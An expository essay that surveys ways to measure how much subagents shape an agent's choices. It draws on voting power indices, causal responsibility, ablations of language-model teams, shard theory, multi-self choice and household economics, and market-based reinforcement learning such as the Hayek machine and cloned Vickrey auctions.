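The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a fair coin, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index treats every order of joining as equally likely. We can also derive the Shapley–Shubik index by supposing that all members support a proposal with the same probability p, and that p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In the example, A is pivotal unless both others vote no, so A's probability of being pivotal is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², which averages 2/3 over all values of p. Leech's *Power Indices And Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* shows that the Shapley–Shubik index requires stronger assumptions about voting probabilities than the Banzhaf index does.

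Subagents that respond to the same information often vote together, which changes how often each is pivotal. Suppose a proposal passes if A and at least one of B and C vote yes. Each votes yes half the time, but A and B always vote alike, while C votes independently. C is never pivotal, because that would require A to vote yes and B to vote no. B is still pivotal a quarter of the time, when A votes yes and C votes no. B and C have equal power indices, but of the two, only B has any influence in practice.

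Elections don't fit the coin-tossing assumption either. Under this assumption, the chance that one of n votes decides the result is proportional to 1/√n, so an electorate four times as large halves the chance. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on American and European elections and found that the chance is instead roughly proportional to 1/n, so the larger electorate would cut it to about a quarter.

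Napel defends the indices as descriptions of the rules, for comparing the roles that a constitution gives its members before anyone knows what they will vote on. He accepts that they may help little in predicting a particular vote. For a composite agent, the indices could similarly show what an arrangement of subagents makes possible, but measuring how much the subagents influence its actual behaviour would require knowing how often they agree.

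The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices rank the members of any weighted voting body in the same order, but the differences between members can be much larger under one index than the other. In the UN Security Council, a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If we ignore abstentions, this is the same as giving each permanent member 7 votes and every other member 1, with a quota of 39. A permanent member's Banzhaf index is about 10 times that of another member, while its Shapley–Shubik index is about 105 times that of another member.

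A member's measured power also depends on which votes we count, as vetoes show. In a committee of ten in which every member has a veto, a member is pivotal only if the other nine all vote yes, so each has a Banzhaf index of 1/512, even though each can block any proposal. James Coleman's version of the index can be limited to proposals that pass, and by that measure every member has a power of 1.

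Napel recommends choosing an index according to where proposals come from. The Banzhaf index suits yes-or-no votes on proposals that come from outside and aren't adjusted to what the voters want. The Shapley–Shubik index suits proposals that the voters shape themselves, because the last member needed for a majority can demand concessions. The Banzhaf index is therefore more appropriate if a fixed planner suggests actions for subagents to accept or reject, and the Shapley–Shubik index is more appropriate if the subagents negotiate the plan.

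For committees that divide a prize, he recommends the nucleolus, the division that makes the most dissatisfied coalition as satisfied as possible, then the next most dissatisfied, and so on. In Brodie's example, the nucleolus gives A the whole prize. If B received anything, A and C would get less than all of it, although they could have claimed it all without B. A and B could likewise claim it all without C, so C gets nothing either. A's power is therefore 3/4, 2/3 or 1, depending on what the committee is doing.

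### Influence on a single decision

To explain a particular choice, we could ask whether it would have been different without a given subagent. This test fails when several subagents would each have been enough. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, consider a candidate who wins 11–0. Changing any single vote would not change the winner, so the test implies that no voter caused the victory.

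Their solution is to count the fewest other things that would have to change to make a vote critical. If that number is k, the voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides to make a given vote critical, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1.

In the committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes, this measure varies from one decision to the next. If all three members vote yes, A's responsibility is 1. B and C each have a responsibility of 1/2, because each one's vote becomes critical only if the other switches. If C votes no and the proposal still passes, B's responsibility rises to 1 and C's falls to 0.

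The calculation requires a causal model of how the decision was made. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. In a model that includes only the two throws and the broken bottle, each child has a responsibility of 1/2. In a model that also records whose rock hit, Billy's responsibility is 0. A subagent that was about to send someone to bed when another did so first is in Billy's position. To tell the two subagents apart, an investigator would need to know the order of events inside the agent.

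If each of the eleven voters in an 11–0 victory has a responsibility of 1/6, their responsibilities add up to more than 1. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses the Shapley value, which generalizes the Shapley–Shubik index. The Shapley value gives no credit to an agent that contributes nothing, and it would give each of the eleven voters 1/11 of the credit.

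Sometimes it makes more sense to assign influence to a group than to its individual members. If two cars are each blocking a gate, moving only one leaves it blocked, but moving both clears it. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) studies such cases among agents that restrict one another's movements. Its algorithm checks individuals and groups to find the smallest sets of agents that restrict another agent. Testing subagents one at a time could likewise miss the influence of two subagents when either alone is enough to produce the same choice.

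### Removing or replacing a part

An investigator who can alter the parts of a system doesn't have to guess how they would vote. She can intervene on one and measure the result. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, did this with teams of language models, each of which had its own role, such as a planner or a coordinator. They define the influence of part i as

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [ν(S and i) − ν(S)]

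Here S is the set of other parts that the investigator has already altered, ν is the system's average score after the alterations, and w(S) is the weight she gives to S. If she alters only one part at a time, S is always empty. If she gives every set the same weight, alters parts by making them vote no, and scores each decision as pass or fail, the formula gives the negative of the Banzhaf index.

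A subagent's measured influence depends heavily on how it is altered. On PlanCraft, a planning test based on the game Minecraft, Lu and colleagues compared removing an agent with swapping the model in its role for another. They scored how evenly influence was spread across the team, with 1 meaning perfectly evenly. In teams with a central coordinator, the score was 0.58 for removal and 0.93 for replacement. Removing the coordinator can stop the whole team from working, which makes it look very influential even if any competent model could do its job. They conclude that importance is "intervention-dependent rather than intrinsic".

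They also had a language model estimate how well the team would have done without one of its members, which took less computation than rerunning the team. These estimates disagreed with actual runs in 30% to 52% of PlanCraft cases, mostly because the model predicted success when the reduced team failed. A more capable model did no better. So a plausible story about how a system would behave without one of its parts is poor evidence of that part's influence.

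Altering one agent at a time identified the most important agents about as well as testing many combinations, using between a half and a twelfth of the resources. This worked for the teams tested, but it would find no influence in the 11–0 election. An agent's influence also depends on which outcome is measured. In a team that made medical diagnoses, some agents made the team's answers more accurate but less ethical.

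In a brain or a single neural network, removing one part may also damage others that share its cells or parameters. The measured effect would then be too large, or would come from the damage to those other parts.

### Values as influences that depend on the situation

An average over many decisions can hide that a subagent controls the choice in some situations and has no effect in others. Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, includes this variation in its definition of a value. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, that reinforcement creates. For example, when someone tells a joke and her friend smiles, the smile activates her brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke.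 After many such events, she is more likely to do things that please her friends when they are present.

On this theory, a shard usually concerns something in the agent's picture of the world, such as juice or a friend, rather than the reward that created it. A baby's juice shard activates when juice is nearby and pushes a shared planner towards plans that involve drinking it. It does this in whatever way has worked before, such as by calling up a memory of juice. Many shards therefore do no planning of their own, and some are hardly more than reflexes. If a subagent is anything with its own aims, beliefs or policy, a juice shard could still count as a very simple one.

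More sophisticated shards can influence decisions they never directly take part in. For example, someone's concern for her health may lead her to walk home by a route that avoids the sweet shop. Her desire for sweets then never becomes active, and it gradually weakens because it stops being reinforced. If we counted only the bids made inside the shop, we would miss most of the health concern's influence.

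### Attempts to make shards exact

An early objection was that shard theory had no numbers in it. The theory didn't specify how strong each shard is, how the planner combines their bids or how to find the shards in a given agent. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* tries to supply some of this by giving each shard a bidding power for each feature of its surroundings. In its example, one shard likes doughnuts and the other likes being thin:

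| Feature | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in an adjacent room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

The framework doesn't specify how to combine several features. If there is one doughnut in the room and another next door, the doughnut shard has a power of 10 + 5 = 15 if we add, and 10 × 5 = 50 if we multiply. The rule can change which shard wins. Suppose the agent is in a room with a mirror, and two adjacent rooms each contain a doughnut. Adding gives the doughnut shard 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 and the thinness shard 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. Multiplying gives them 25 and 10. Putting an agent in such a room could therefore provide some evidence about the rule, provided that the second doughnut counts as much as the first. The framework doesn't specify that either, nor whether shards know one another's plans or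 can make commitments.

One suggested test of the framework is to train an agent in a grid of rooms with doughnuts and mirrors. Eating a doughnut would bring a small immediate reward and a larger penalty several steps later. The researcher would then propose some shards, estimate their bidding powers and try to predict the agent's moves. The proposal would fail if no consistent set of bids predicted the moves. It would also fail if the bids amounted to a list of the agent's move in every possible situation, because such a list would fit any behaviour.

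Someone could explain any action by inventing a shard for it, so to prevent this the framework also assumes that shards are fairly far-sighted utility maximisers. This assumption makes the model easier to test, but it conflicts with the original idea that shards mostly repeat what has worked before. If the predictions failed, defenders could blame the added assumption instead of the theory.

Another proposal, from 2025, looks for shards in the training process. It takes a shard to be a set of computations that similar past reinforcement events produced. Each event, a reward or penalty during training, slightly changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. The proposal treats two events as similar if they change the parameters in similar ways. To group the events, it would use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each change from a few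 patterns out of a large stock. Each pattern would count as a shard.

The method is hard to apply to large networks because they have billions of parameters, which training changes many times. The researcher might have to track only a small part of the network and keep only the most recent changes. A small number of patterns may also not be enough to reconstruct the changes accurately. Encouragingly, each round of reinforcement learning changes relatively few parameters in a language model that has already learned to predict text.

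With this definition, an investigator could remove one pattern from the trained network and see which decisions changed and in which situations. Clustering alone wouldn't show that a pattern was a value, because a group of similar changes might make the network prefer honesty or might just make it end its answers with a full stop.

### What the theory predicts

A reader asked defenders of Pope and Turner's theory for predictions that an experiment could refute. They replied that the theory is easiest to refute through its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain doesn't learn by reinforcement. A person's shards depend on the details of her past, so the theory rules out few values and is hard to test by looking at what people want. But if researchers controlled an agent's training, they could check whether rewarding it in one kind of situation created an influence that appeared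 mainly in similar ones. Turner began doing experiments, and later took a maze-solving network as evidence that trained systems develop several such influences.

Shard theory comes closest to coalitional agency in its claim that shards bargain. Udell and Noosphere89 suggest in an encyclopedia entry on the theory that large networks may contain shards intelligent enough to negotiate with one another, and that this could explain why people act against their better judgment. One critic doubted that anything so sophisticated happens between shards in the brain. He also doubted that an AI system would preserve its values through coalitions of shards, and thought a single far-sighted shard might take over or many might merge into one.

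Competing bids alone can make an agent inconsistent. The agent in the example may resist a doughnut in front of a mirror and eat one in the next room without any negotiation between its shards. In bargaining, a shard gives way in one situation in return for something in another. To test for bargaining, an experimenter could remove the mirrors from distant rooms without changing the consequences of eating a doughnut in the agent's current room. If the shards only bid, the agent's behaviour in the current room should stay the same. If the doughnut shard had been holding back there in exchange for concessions near the distant mirrors, it would no longer have a reason to hold back.

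## What choices alone reveal about the subagents behind them

The test with mirrors and doughnuts relies only on what the agent does, so an experimenter could run it without looking inside the agent. Economists have studied how much choices alone can show. When a single person chooses inconsistently, almost any theory of inner conflict fits the choices. Economists have learned more from households, where they know the members exist.

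### Two rankings for one customer

In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a customer who orders chicken when a restaurant offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when the menu also includes frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes explains both orders, because any ranking that puts steak first among the three also puts it above chicken. The customer violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires someone who chooses an option from a menu to also choose it from any shorter menu that includes it. This rule is separate from the Independence axiom for lotteries, despite the similar name.

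Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, explain such behaviour with several rankings, one of which governs each menu. The customer needs two:

- With frog's legs on the menu, he ranks steak first, then chicken, then frog's legs.
- Without them, he ranks chicken first, then steak, then frog's legs.

The customer may be a single agent who learns something from the menu, rather than two subagents with these rankings. A kitchen that can cook frog's legs can probably cook a good steak too.

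Another pair of rankings fits equally well. We can keep the first ranking and replace the second with frog's legs, chicken, steak. When the restaurant has no frog's legs, chicken is the best available dish on the new ranking. So we can't tell from the customer's orders whether his second subagent likes frog's legs most or least.

The same method works for any number of options. An agent's choice function lists what it picks from every menu. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings can explain any choice function over N options. To see why, pick an option b that the agent doesn't choose when everything is available. For each other option, write a ranking that puts that option first and b second. If the agent chooses anything except b, the ranking with that choice at the top explains it. If the agent chooses b, at least one option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with the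 missing option at the top explains the choice because b comes second.

With three options there are 24 possible choice functions. Six of them fit a single ranking, and the other 18 need two. With four options there are 20,736 choice functions, of which 24 fit a single ranking, and three rankings are always enough to explain the rest. So no observed choices could refute a theory that allows any number of subagents and lets any of them take charge of any menu.

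A theory with few rankings is informative, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that almost all choice functions require the full N − 1 rankings when N is large. By their bound, fewer than 2 in 1,000 choice functions over 20 options can be explained with 18 rankings or fewer. If two rankings explained someone's choices among 20 options, those choices would be strikingly regular.

But the smallest number of rankings that can explain an agent's choices isn't a count of its parts. Always ordering the second-cheapest wine is one simple habit, yet explaining it takes 3 rankings for a list of 8 wines and 10 for a list of 1,000. Explaining a voter who always picks the middle candidate on the left-right spectrum takes more than 40 rankings if there are 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed rankings the voter tries to balance might explain this behaviour better. As with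 the order dimension of a veto committee, the number of rankings depends on how we assume the subagents interact.

An agent's choices can also fail to reveal that she has two motives. Suppose a donor gives as much as anyone asks, unless that would leave her short of money, in which case she considers only herself. Asked for £50, she gives it rather than nothing. Offered the choice of giving £50, £200 or nothing, she can't spare £200, so she gives nothing. No single ranking explains both choices. Suppose instead that she is generous only when she can give at least £100, and otherwise keeps her money. This description still includes both generosity and self-interest, but a single ranking explains all her choices: £200, then nothing, then £50.

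### How many selves a theory can absorb

The theory might become testable if we specify how the selves combine, instead of letting a different self choose from each menu. The rule for combining them must depend on the menu, since adding up fixed utilities would produce a single ranking for all menus.

Suppose a person has a cautious self and a greedy self. The cautious self has a weight of 0.6 and rates chicken 3, steak 2 and frog's legs 0. The greedy self has a weight of 0.4 and rates steak 1 and the others 0. The person rescales each self's ratings to run from 0 to 1 over the dishes on the menu, multiplies them by that self's weight and adds them up. If the menu has only steak and chicken, chicken wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding frog's legs gives the cautious self a new lowest-rated dish, so its rescaled rating for steak rises from 0 to 2/3. Steak's total is then 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 = 0.8, which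 beats chicken's 0.6.

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even a fully specified rule typically has no testable implications if the number of selves is unlimited. The number of violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives that a model is sure to accommodate grows in proportion to its number of selves. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), finds that five selves per violation are generally enough if the rule doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities. A model with ten selves would then fit almost anyone with up to two inconsistencies, whatever they were. To test the model, an investigator would need to limit the number of selves on independent grounds, then observe a person with more inconsistencies than that many selves are sure to accommodate.

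Choices reveal more about the selves when each self has a fixed role. *Torn between want and should* (Borah and Garg, 2020) models a conflict between a want-self and a should-self. The person first eliminates the options that one self ranks worst. Suppose the should-self eliminates one option and the want-self chooses from the rest. If the should-self ranks chicken above steak and steak above frog's legs, it eliminates steak from the short menu and frog's legs from the long one. A want-self that prefers steak to chicken then makes the customer's two choices, chicken from the short menu and steak from the long one.

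Under this version, choices from pairs follow the should-self's ranking, so they can't form a cycle. The person also can't choose from three dishes the one that loses to both others in pairs. The model therefore allows only 12 of the 24 choice functions, although it has as many rankings as the unrestricted model, which allows all 24. The customer's choices still don't reveal how his want-self ranks frog's legs, because his should-self removes them before his want-self can consider them.

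Other restrictions come from bargaining between the selves. In *Reason-based choice*, De Clippel and Eliaz treat each self as one criterion for judging the options, and the choice as a cooperative agreement between selves. They use this to explain why people often choose a middle option, or one that is clearly better than another option. Choices can contradict such models. A thesis chapter by Petralia, written with Alfio Giarlotta and Stephen Watson, shows that most known models of limited rationality can explain only a share of choice functions that falls towards zero as the number of options grows.

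An investigator can also assume that the menu doesn't affect which self takes charge. In a random utility model, chance selects a ranking with the same probabilities whatever the menu, so adding a dish can never make an existing dish more likely to be chosen. The customer's choices contradict this model, because adding frog's legs raises his chance of ordering steak from 0 to 100%.

The refutation depends on how we describe the dishes. *Random Utility with Aggregated Alternatives* (2025) finds that these models rule out surprisingly little when the data lump several options into one category. If "steak" means a better cut in restaurants that serve frog's legs, the customer may have a single stable ranking after all. One way to restore the models' full testable content is to keep the options in each category the same on every menu.

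### Price responses in a household

Economists have a firmer starting point when they study couples than when they study the selves within one person, because they already know that a couple has two members. The collective model of the household assumes only that a household's decisions are Pareto-optimal. The household then acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with weights that may change with prices, wages and income. For instance, if Ann's wage rises, she could live better alone, which may increase the weight on her utility.

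An outsider can detect the members only because these weights change, since a household with fixed weights would buy what a single consumer would.

Economists record responses to prices in the Slutsky matrix, S. Its entry Sᵢⱼ is the change in purchases of good i when good j becomes slightly more expensive and the buyer receives just enough extra money to afford the old basket. For a single utility maximiser, the matrix is symmetric. The effect of the price of tea on purchases of coffee equals the effect of the price of coffee on purchases of tea. For a couple, the matrix has an additional part:

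Sᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ + uᵢvⱼ

Here Σ is the symmetric matrix of responses that would occur if the bargaining weights were held fixed. The number vⱼ is how much the price of good j shifts Ann's weight, and uᵢ is how much a shift in her weight changes purchases of good i.

Suppose a bottle of wine costs twice as much as a book, and raising Ann's weight by 0.1 makes the couple buy two more books and one fewer bottle each month. If a rise in Ann's wage increases her weight by 0.02, the change in weight adds 0.4 books and removes 0.2 bottles. If a rise in Bob's wage lowers her weight by 0.01, the change in weight removes 0.2 books and adds 0.1 bottles. Any change in her weight moves books and bottles in opposite directions, in a ratio of two to one. The additional part therefore has rank one, meaning that every column is a multiple of the same list of numbers. With three members there are two independent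 weights, so the additional part can have rank two.

To test the condition, an investigator subtracts from each entry of the matrix its mirror image across the diagonal, which removes the symmetric part. The resulting matrix must have rank 0 for one decision-maker and at most 2 for a couple. Its rank is always even, and the budget constraint removes one dimension, so a rank above 2 is possible only with at least five goods. With fewer, the test can't distinguish a couple from a larger group.

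Browning and Chiappori derived this condition in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998) and tested it on Canadian surveys of household spending, treating single people and couples separately. Symmetry failed for couples but not for single people, and the couples' responses were consistent with the sum of a symmetric matrix and a rank-one matrix. The single people served as a control group, since careless record-keeping or an unsuitable formula for demand should have made symmetry fail for them too. The evidence for the rank-one condition is weaker, because a rank test can easily miss a violation in a small sample.

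Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, report similar results from later studies and explain how to use the rank to estimate how many people in a family take part in its decisions. The estimate is a minimum, since any demand that passes the test for two members also passes it for three. It also assumes that the family's decisions are Pareto-optimal. If a couple's members decide separately how much to contribute to shared goods, the additional part can have a rank as high as the number of those goods, so the method could count the couple as three or more people.

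Chiappori and Ekeland also prove a partial converse. Any smooth demand that satisfies the condition can come from a Pareto-optimal group of the given size, at least for small changes in prices. Passing the test therefore shows only that a two-person explanation is possible. *Characterizing Group Behavior*, their 2005 paper, adds that purchases alone don't reveal whether members share goods or consume them privately.

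### Recovering what each member wants

Even if an investigator knows that there are two members, she can't generally work out their preferences from what they buy together. Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior*, prove this for couples who share everything by making each member slightly spiteful. Let A be Ann's utility and B be Bob's, and define

A′ = A − 0.1B and B′ = B − 0.1A

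Then A′ + 0.1B′ = 0.99A and B′ + 0.1A′ = 0.99B. Any change that raised both A′ and B′ would therefore raise both A and B, so any choice that is Pareto-optimal for the original couple is also Pareto-optimal for the spiteful one. If the original weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the spiteful couple makes the same purchases with weights of about 0.58 and 0.42. Other degrees of spite can produce the same purchases too, so infinitely many couples fit them.

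This construction requires each new utility to rise with every good. If Bob is indifferent to novels and Ann loves them, B′ falls whenever Ann gets another novel, which violates this requirement. An investigator who knows Bob is indifferent to novels can therefore reject the spiteful version.

Chiappori and Ekeland prove that if each member of a couple consumes one good that the other doesn't, and they share everything else, their joint purchases generally determine both members' preferences and their bargaining weights on any chosen utility scale. If some of the other goods are private, the purchases generally determine how any change in prices or income affects each member's welfare, but not exactly how the couple divide their spending. For larger groups, Chiappori and Ekeland (2009), in *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior*, use the weaker condition that each member is excluded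 from consuming at least one good.

A simplified version of the example in the supplement to that paper shows how the recovery works. Ann and Bob each have an ideal way to divide a budget, and the household's spending is the average of the two, weighted by bargaining power. Only Ann reads novels and only Bob fishes. A change in divorce law then strengthens Ann's position:

| Share of spending | Before | After |
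|---|---|---|
| Novels | 10% | 12% |
| Fishing tackle | 15% | 12% |
| Food | 40% | 42% |
| Everything else | 35% | 34% |

Let λ be Ann's weight before the change. Spending on novels rises by a fifth, so her weight must rise to 1.2λ. Spending on tackle falls by a fifth, so Bob's must fall to 0.8(1 − λ). The new weights add up to one:

1.2λ + 0.8(1 − λ) = 1

Ann's weight was therefore 0.5 and is now 0.6. These weights imply that she would spend 20% of her own budget on novels and Bob would spend 30% of his on tackle. The food spending fits these weights only if her ideal food share is 50% and his is 30%.

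If the law hadn't changed, we would have only the first column. It fits these weights and tastes, but it also fits a household in which Ann has a weight of 0.25 and would spend 40% on novels, while Bob would spend 20% on tackle. Exclusive goods don't help us tell such households apart if bargaining power never changes.

Economists call the divorce law a distribution factor because it affects what a household does only by changing its members' bargaining power. Chiappori and Ekeland describe a study of couples' working hours that used two such factors, divorce laws and the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market. Where these favoured women, wives worked less and husbands worked more. After South Africa extended pensions to many black people who had not received them before, the pensions' effect on children's health depended on whether the recipient was a man or a woman.

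It is an assumption that such a factor doesn't change tastes, but a second factor makes it partly testable. If neither factor changes a couple's tastes, both act only through a single weight, the balance of power between the partners, so they must change purchases in the same proportions. If a higher ratio of men to women adds two novels and removes one fishing trip, a legal change that adds four novels must remove two trips. If it doesn't, at least one factor affects something besides the balance of power, or the household has more than two decision-makers.

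Choosing a convenient formula can also produce a misleadingly precise answer. Chiappori and Ekeland give an example in which standard utility functions yield a single estimate for every parameter of a couple's preferences, although infinitely many other models predict the same behaviour. A better fit to the data would not remove this problem.

### Applying the method to one mind or program

The theorems don't require the members to be people. The closest case to the parts of one mind is probably a household that shares everything, because one body eats the dinner and it affects both the health subagent and the pleasure subagent. An exclusive good would then be an outcome that matters to only one subagent. Prices would be the rates at which the agent can exchange one outcome for another, such as how much sleep the tired worker loses by finishing a page.

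A survey can record who in a family goes fishing, but nobody can observe which subagent enjoys a finished page. If an investigator assumes that only the work subagent cares about pages, but the sleep subagent wants them too because unfinished work keeps the person awake, the method would give wrong estimates of both subagents' preferences.

Distribution factors are just as difficult to find. Coffee might strengthen the work subagent's position, or it might reduce the need for sleep, which changes what the sleep subagent wants. Comparing coffee with a deadline could help. Suppose coffee leads to two more pages and an hour less sleep, while a deadline leads to two more pages and an hour less television. Then coffee and the deadline can't both work only by shifting power between the same two subagents.

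An engineer can experiment more freely on a program she built than researchers can on a household. If the program has an internal market, she can give one bidder more money, which changes how much it can bid without changing what it values. She can also restart the program from the same state under many different prices, which brings her closer than any household survey to the complete knowledge of demand that the theorems assume. But she can't add money to an account until she knows where it is, so she must find the subagents first and can use this method only to learn what they want.

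Chiappori and Ekeland stress that the method can't recover the members of a group that behaves as a single consumer, such as subagents with fixed weights. The results for single people in Browning and Chiappori's surveys are therefore compatible with subagents whose relative power stays constant, but they count against subagents whose power shifts substantially with the prices of ordinary goods. Household surveys also add up spending over weeks or months, so they probably wouldn't show a struggle over whether to go to bed.

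## Experiments with agents built from competing learners

Engineers who build an agent from several learning programs know which reward each program gets and how the programs decide together, so they can compare the arrangement with a single learner on the same task. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Some researchers connect the learners through an internal market. Others give each learner a different reward and let a central program, called an arbitrator, pick the action.

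### Paying the previous winner

John Holland's bucket brigade (1985) rewards the preparatory steps that bounded rational inductive agents neglect. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a series of first-price auctions in which subagents bid for the right to act on the current state of the world. The winner pays its bid to the subagent that won the previous auction and so produced that state.

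Suppose a mender fixes a bicycle's puncture, and a rider then cycles to work, where the agent receives a reward of 10. If the rider bids 2 for the mended bicycle, the mender receives 2 and the rider makes a profit of 8. A rival rider can win by bidding 3, and competition raises the price until it is close to 10. The mender can then afford to bid almost 10 for a punctured bicycle, so a subagent that fetches the repair kit also begins to earn money. The effect of the reward moves back one step at a time, although no subagent plans beyond the next sale. Without a rival, the rider could bid almost nothing, and the mender would have almost no income.

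According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the idea further by letting subagents set their own bids and requiring that their trades conserve money. Eric Baum then added strict property rights in a system he called the Hayek machine.

### The Hayek machine

In the Hayek machine, the subagent that wins an auction owns the world until the next one. It collects any reward that arrives in the meantime and then sells the world to the next winner. Ownership discourages damage, because a subagent that knocked over a nearly finished stack of blocks for a small reward would then get a lower price for the world. Without ownership, it could take the reward and leave the loss to the others.

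Conservation of money means that whatever one subagent pays, another receives. If a payment of 5 arrived as 6, two subagents could grow rich by endlessly undoing each other's moves. When trades create no money, the subagents as a group can get richer only by earning rewards from outside.

Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) describes three effects of these prices. The price of a subagent's services comes to estimate the future reward from using it. The auction automatically picks the subagent with the highest estimate. A new subagent can enter only if it is expected to outperform its direct competitors. The machine improves by accumulating useful subagents, eliminating poor ones and refining its prices.

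Baum tested the machine on Blocks World, a simulated table of blocks that a program must rearrange, for instance by copying a stack. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), Baum reports that the machine could efficiently solve arbitrary problems of this kind if it received intermediate rewards and some simple features of the scene. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2001), Baum and Durdanovic started instead with subagents made of random computer code. Their economy learned to solve almost all random problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, whereas competing methods managed stacks of at most 8. It also learned to solve about half of a randomly scrambled Rubik's cube.

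A person could easily write a program that stacks blocks to any height, but the economy found such a procedure by itself. The procedure must have been fairly general, because 200 blocks have far too many arrangements to memorise.

*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* gave the Hayek machine a single bit of memory that any subagent could set to 0 or 1. The task included places that looked identical but required different moves. The subagents learned to set the bit to a different value on each path, so that those acting later could tell the places apart. The solution used one more subagent than it needed, and the paper concludes that much work remains before the approach can handle larger problems.

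### A market with a proof

Baum had noticed that each subagent ought to bid the long-run value of letting it act. Chang and colleagues knew of no proof that subagents seeking their own profit would end up bidding this way, so they designed a market, the cloned Vickrey society, where they could prove it.

Each subagent can change the state of the world in one way, such as moving left, and has a policy for bidding. Its long-run value in a state, written Q, is the total reward the whole agent can expect if this subagent acts now and the best subagent acts at every later step. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, such as 0.99. If every subagent bids its Q, the highest bidder is by definition the one that should act.

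The auctions are second-price, and the winner's profit is

U = r + γB − P

Here r is the reward for the winner's action, B is the highest bid in the next auction, and P is the highest bid from any of the winner's rivals in this one. Losing subagents pay nothing and receive nothing. If the winner earns a reward of 0.1, the highest bid in the next auction is 0.8, and the highest rival bid in this one is 0.7, the winner's profit is 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.192.

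Suppose every other subagent bids its Q. The highest bid in the next auction is then the value of the best way to continue, so r + γB equals the winner's Q. In a second-price auction, a bidder does best to bid what winning is worth to it, which here is its Q. Honest bidding is therefore a Nash equilibrium, because no subagent can gain by bidding anything else while the others bid their Q.

This guarantee is weaker than that of a single second-price auction, because a state's value to its producer depends on what later bidders will pay. If they will pay a lot for a useless state, producing it is profitable. The guarantee is stronger when the task has a fixed last step. Winning the last auction is worth exactly the reward that follows, so honest bidding is best there whatever the others do. Once everyone can count on honest bids in the last auction, the same holds for the one before it, and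 so on back to the start. Chang and colleagues prove that in such tasks honest bidding is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly removing any bid for which some alternative never earns less and sometimes earns more.

### Why each bidder has a duplicate

The profit formula credits the seller with the highest bid but charges the buyer only the second-highest. If the bids are 0.9 and 0.5, the seller receives 0.9 and the buyer pays 0.5, so no subagent pays the remaining 0.4. The top bidder could raise its bid to 5 without paying more, and the seller would then receive 5. Other subagents would learn to produce the state that attracts this bid, whether or not it led to any reward. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

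The remedy is to give every subagent a duplicate that can perform the same action. Since the two have the same Q, they bid the same amount when they bid honestly. The highest and second-highest bids are then equal, so the buyer pays what the seller receives.

Duplicates also help with bad equilibria. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one subagent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second can't profit from outbidding it because it would have to pay 100 for something worth 2. Giving each subagent a duplicate doesn't always remove this equilibrium, since one subagent can still bid 100 while all the rest bid 0. But in the main experiments each pair of duplicates shared a bidding network. If that network bid about 100, the winner would have to pay its duplicate's bid of about 100 for something worth 1, so the network would soon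 learn to bid less.

When bidders share a network, it is harder to say how many subagents there are. Two bidders with the same policy and the same aim look more like one subagent that enters every auction twice, so even the designer's list of bidders may not determine the number of subagents.

### Testing the society

Each bidding network produces a probability distribution from which the subagent draws its bid, so duplicates rarely bid exactly the same amount. Chang and colleagues therefore had to choose which bid determined each payment, and they compared three versions:

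| Version | What the previous winner receives | What the current winner pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | highest bid | highest bid |
| Vickrey | highest bid | second-highest bid |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | second-highest bid | second-highest bid |

They began with a task that has only one decision, so there is no resale. Four options always paid 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In every round, the researchers excluded some bidders at random so that the weaker ones would sometimes win and learn what winning was worth. Subagents with duplicates and second-price auctions learned bids closest to the true rewards and chose best. Without duplicates, the bids were more spread out. This is expected because a subagent whose option is worth 0.8 can beat a rival's bid of 0.6 with any higher bid and still pay 0.6.

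The next experiment used a row of six positions. The agent starts at the left end and receives 0.8 if it reaches the right end within 20 moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving right from the position next to the goal is worth 0.8, while moving left is worth about 0.784 because the agent can still come back. A subagent that overbids slightly can therefore send the agent the wrong way.

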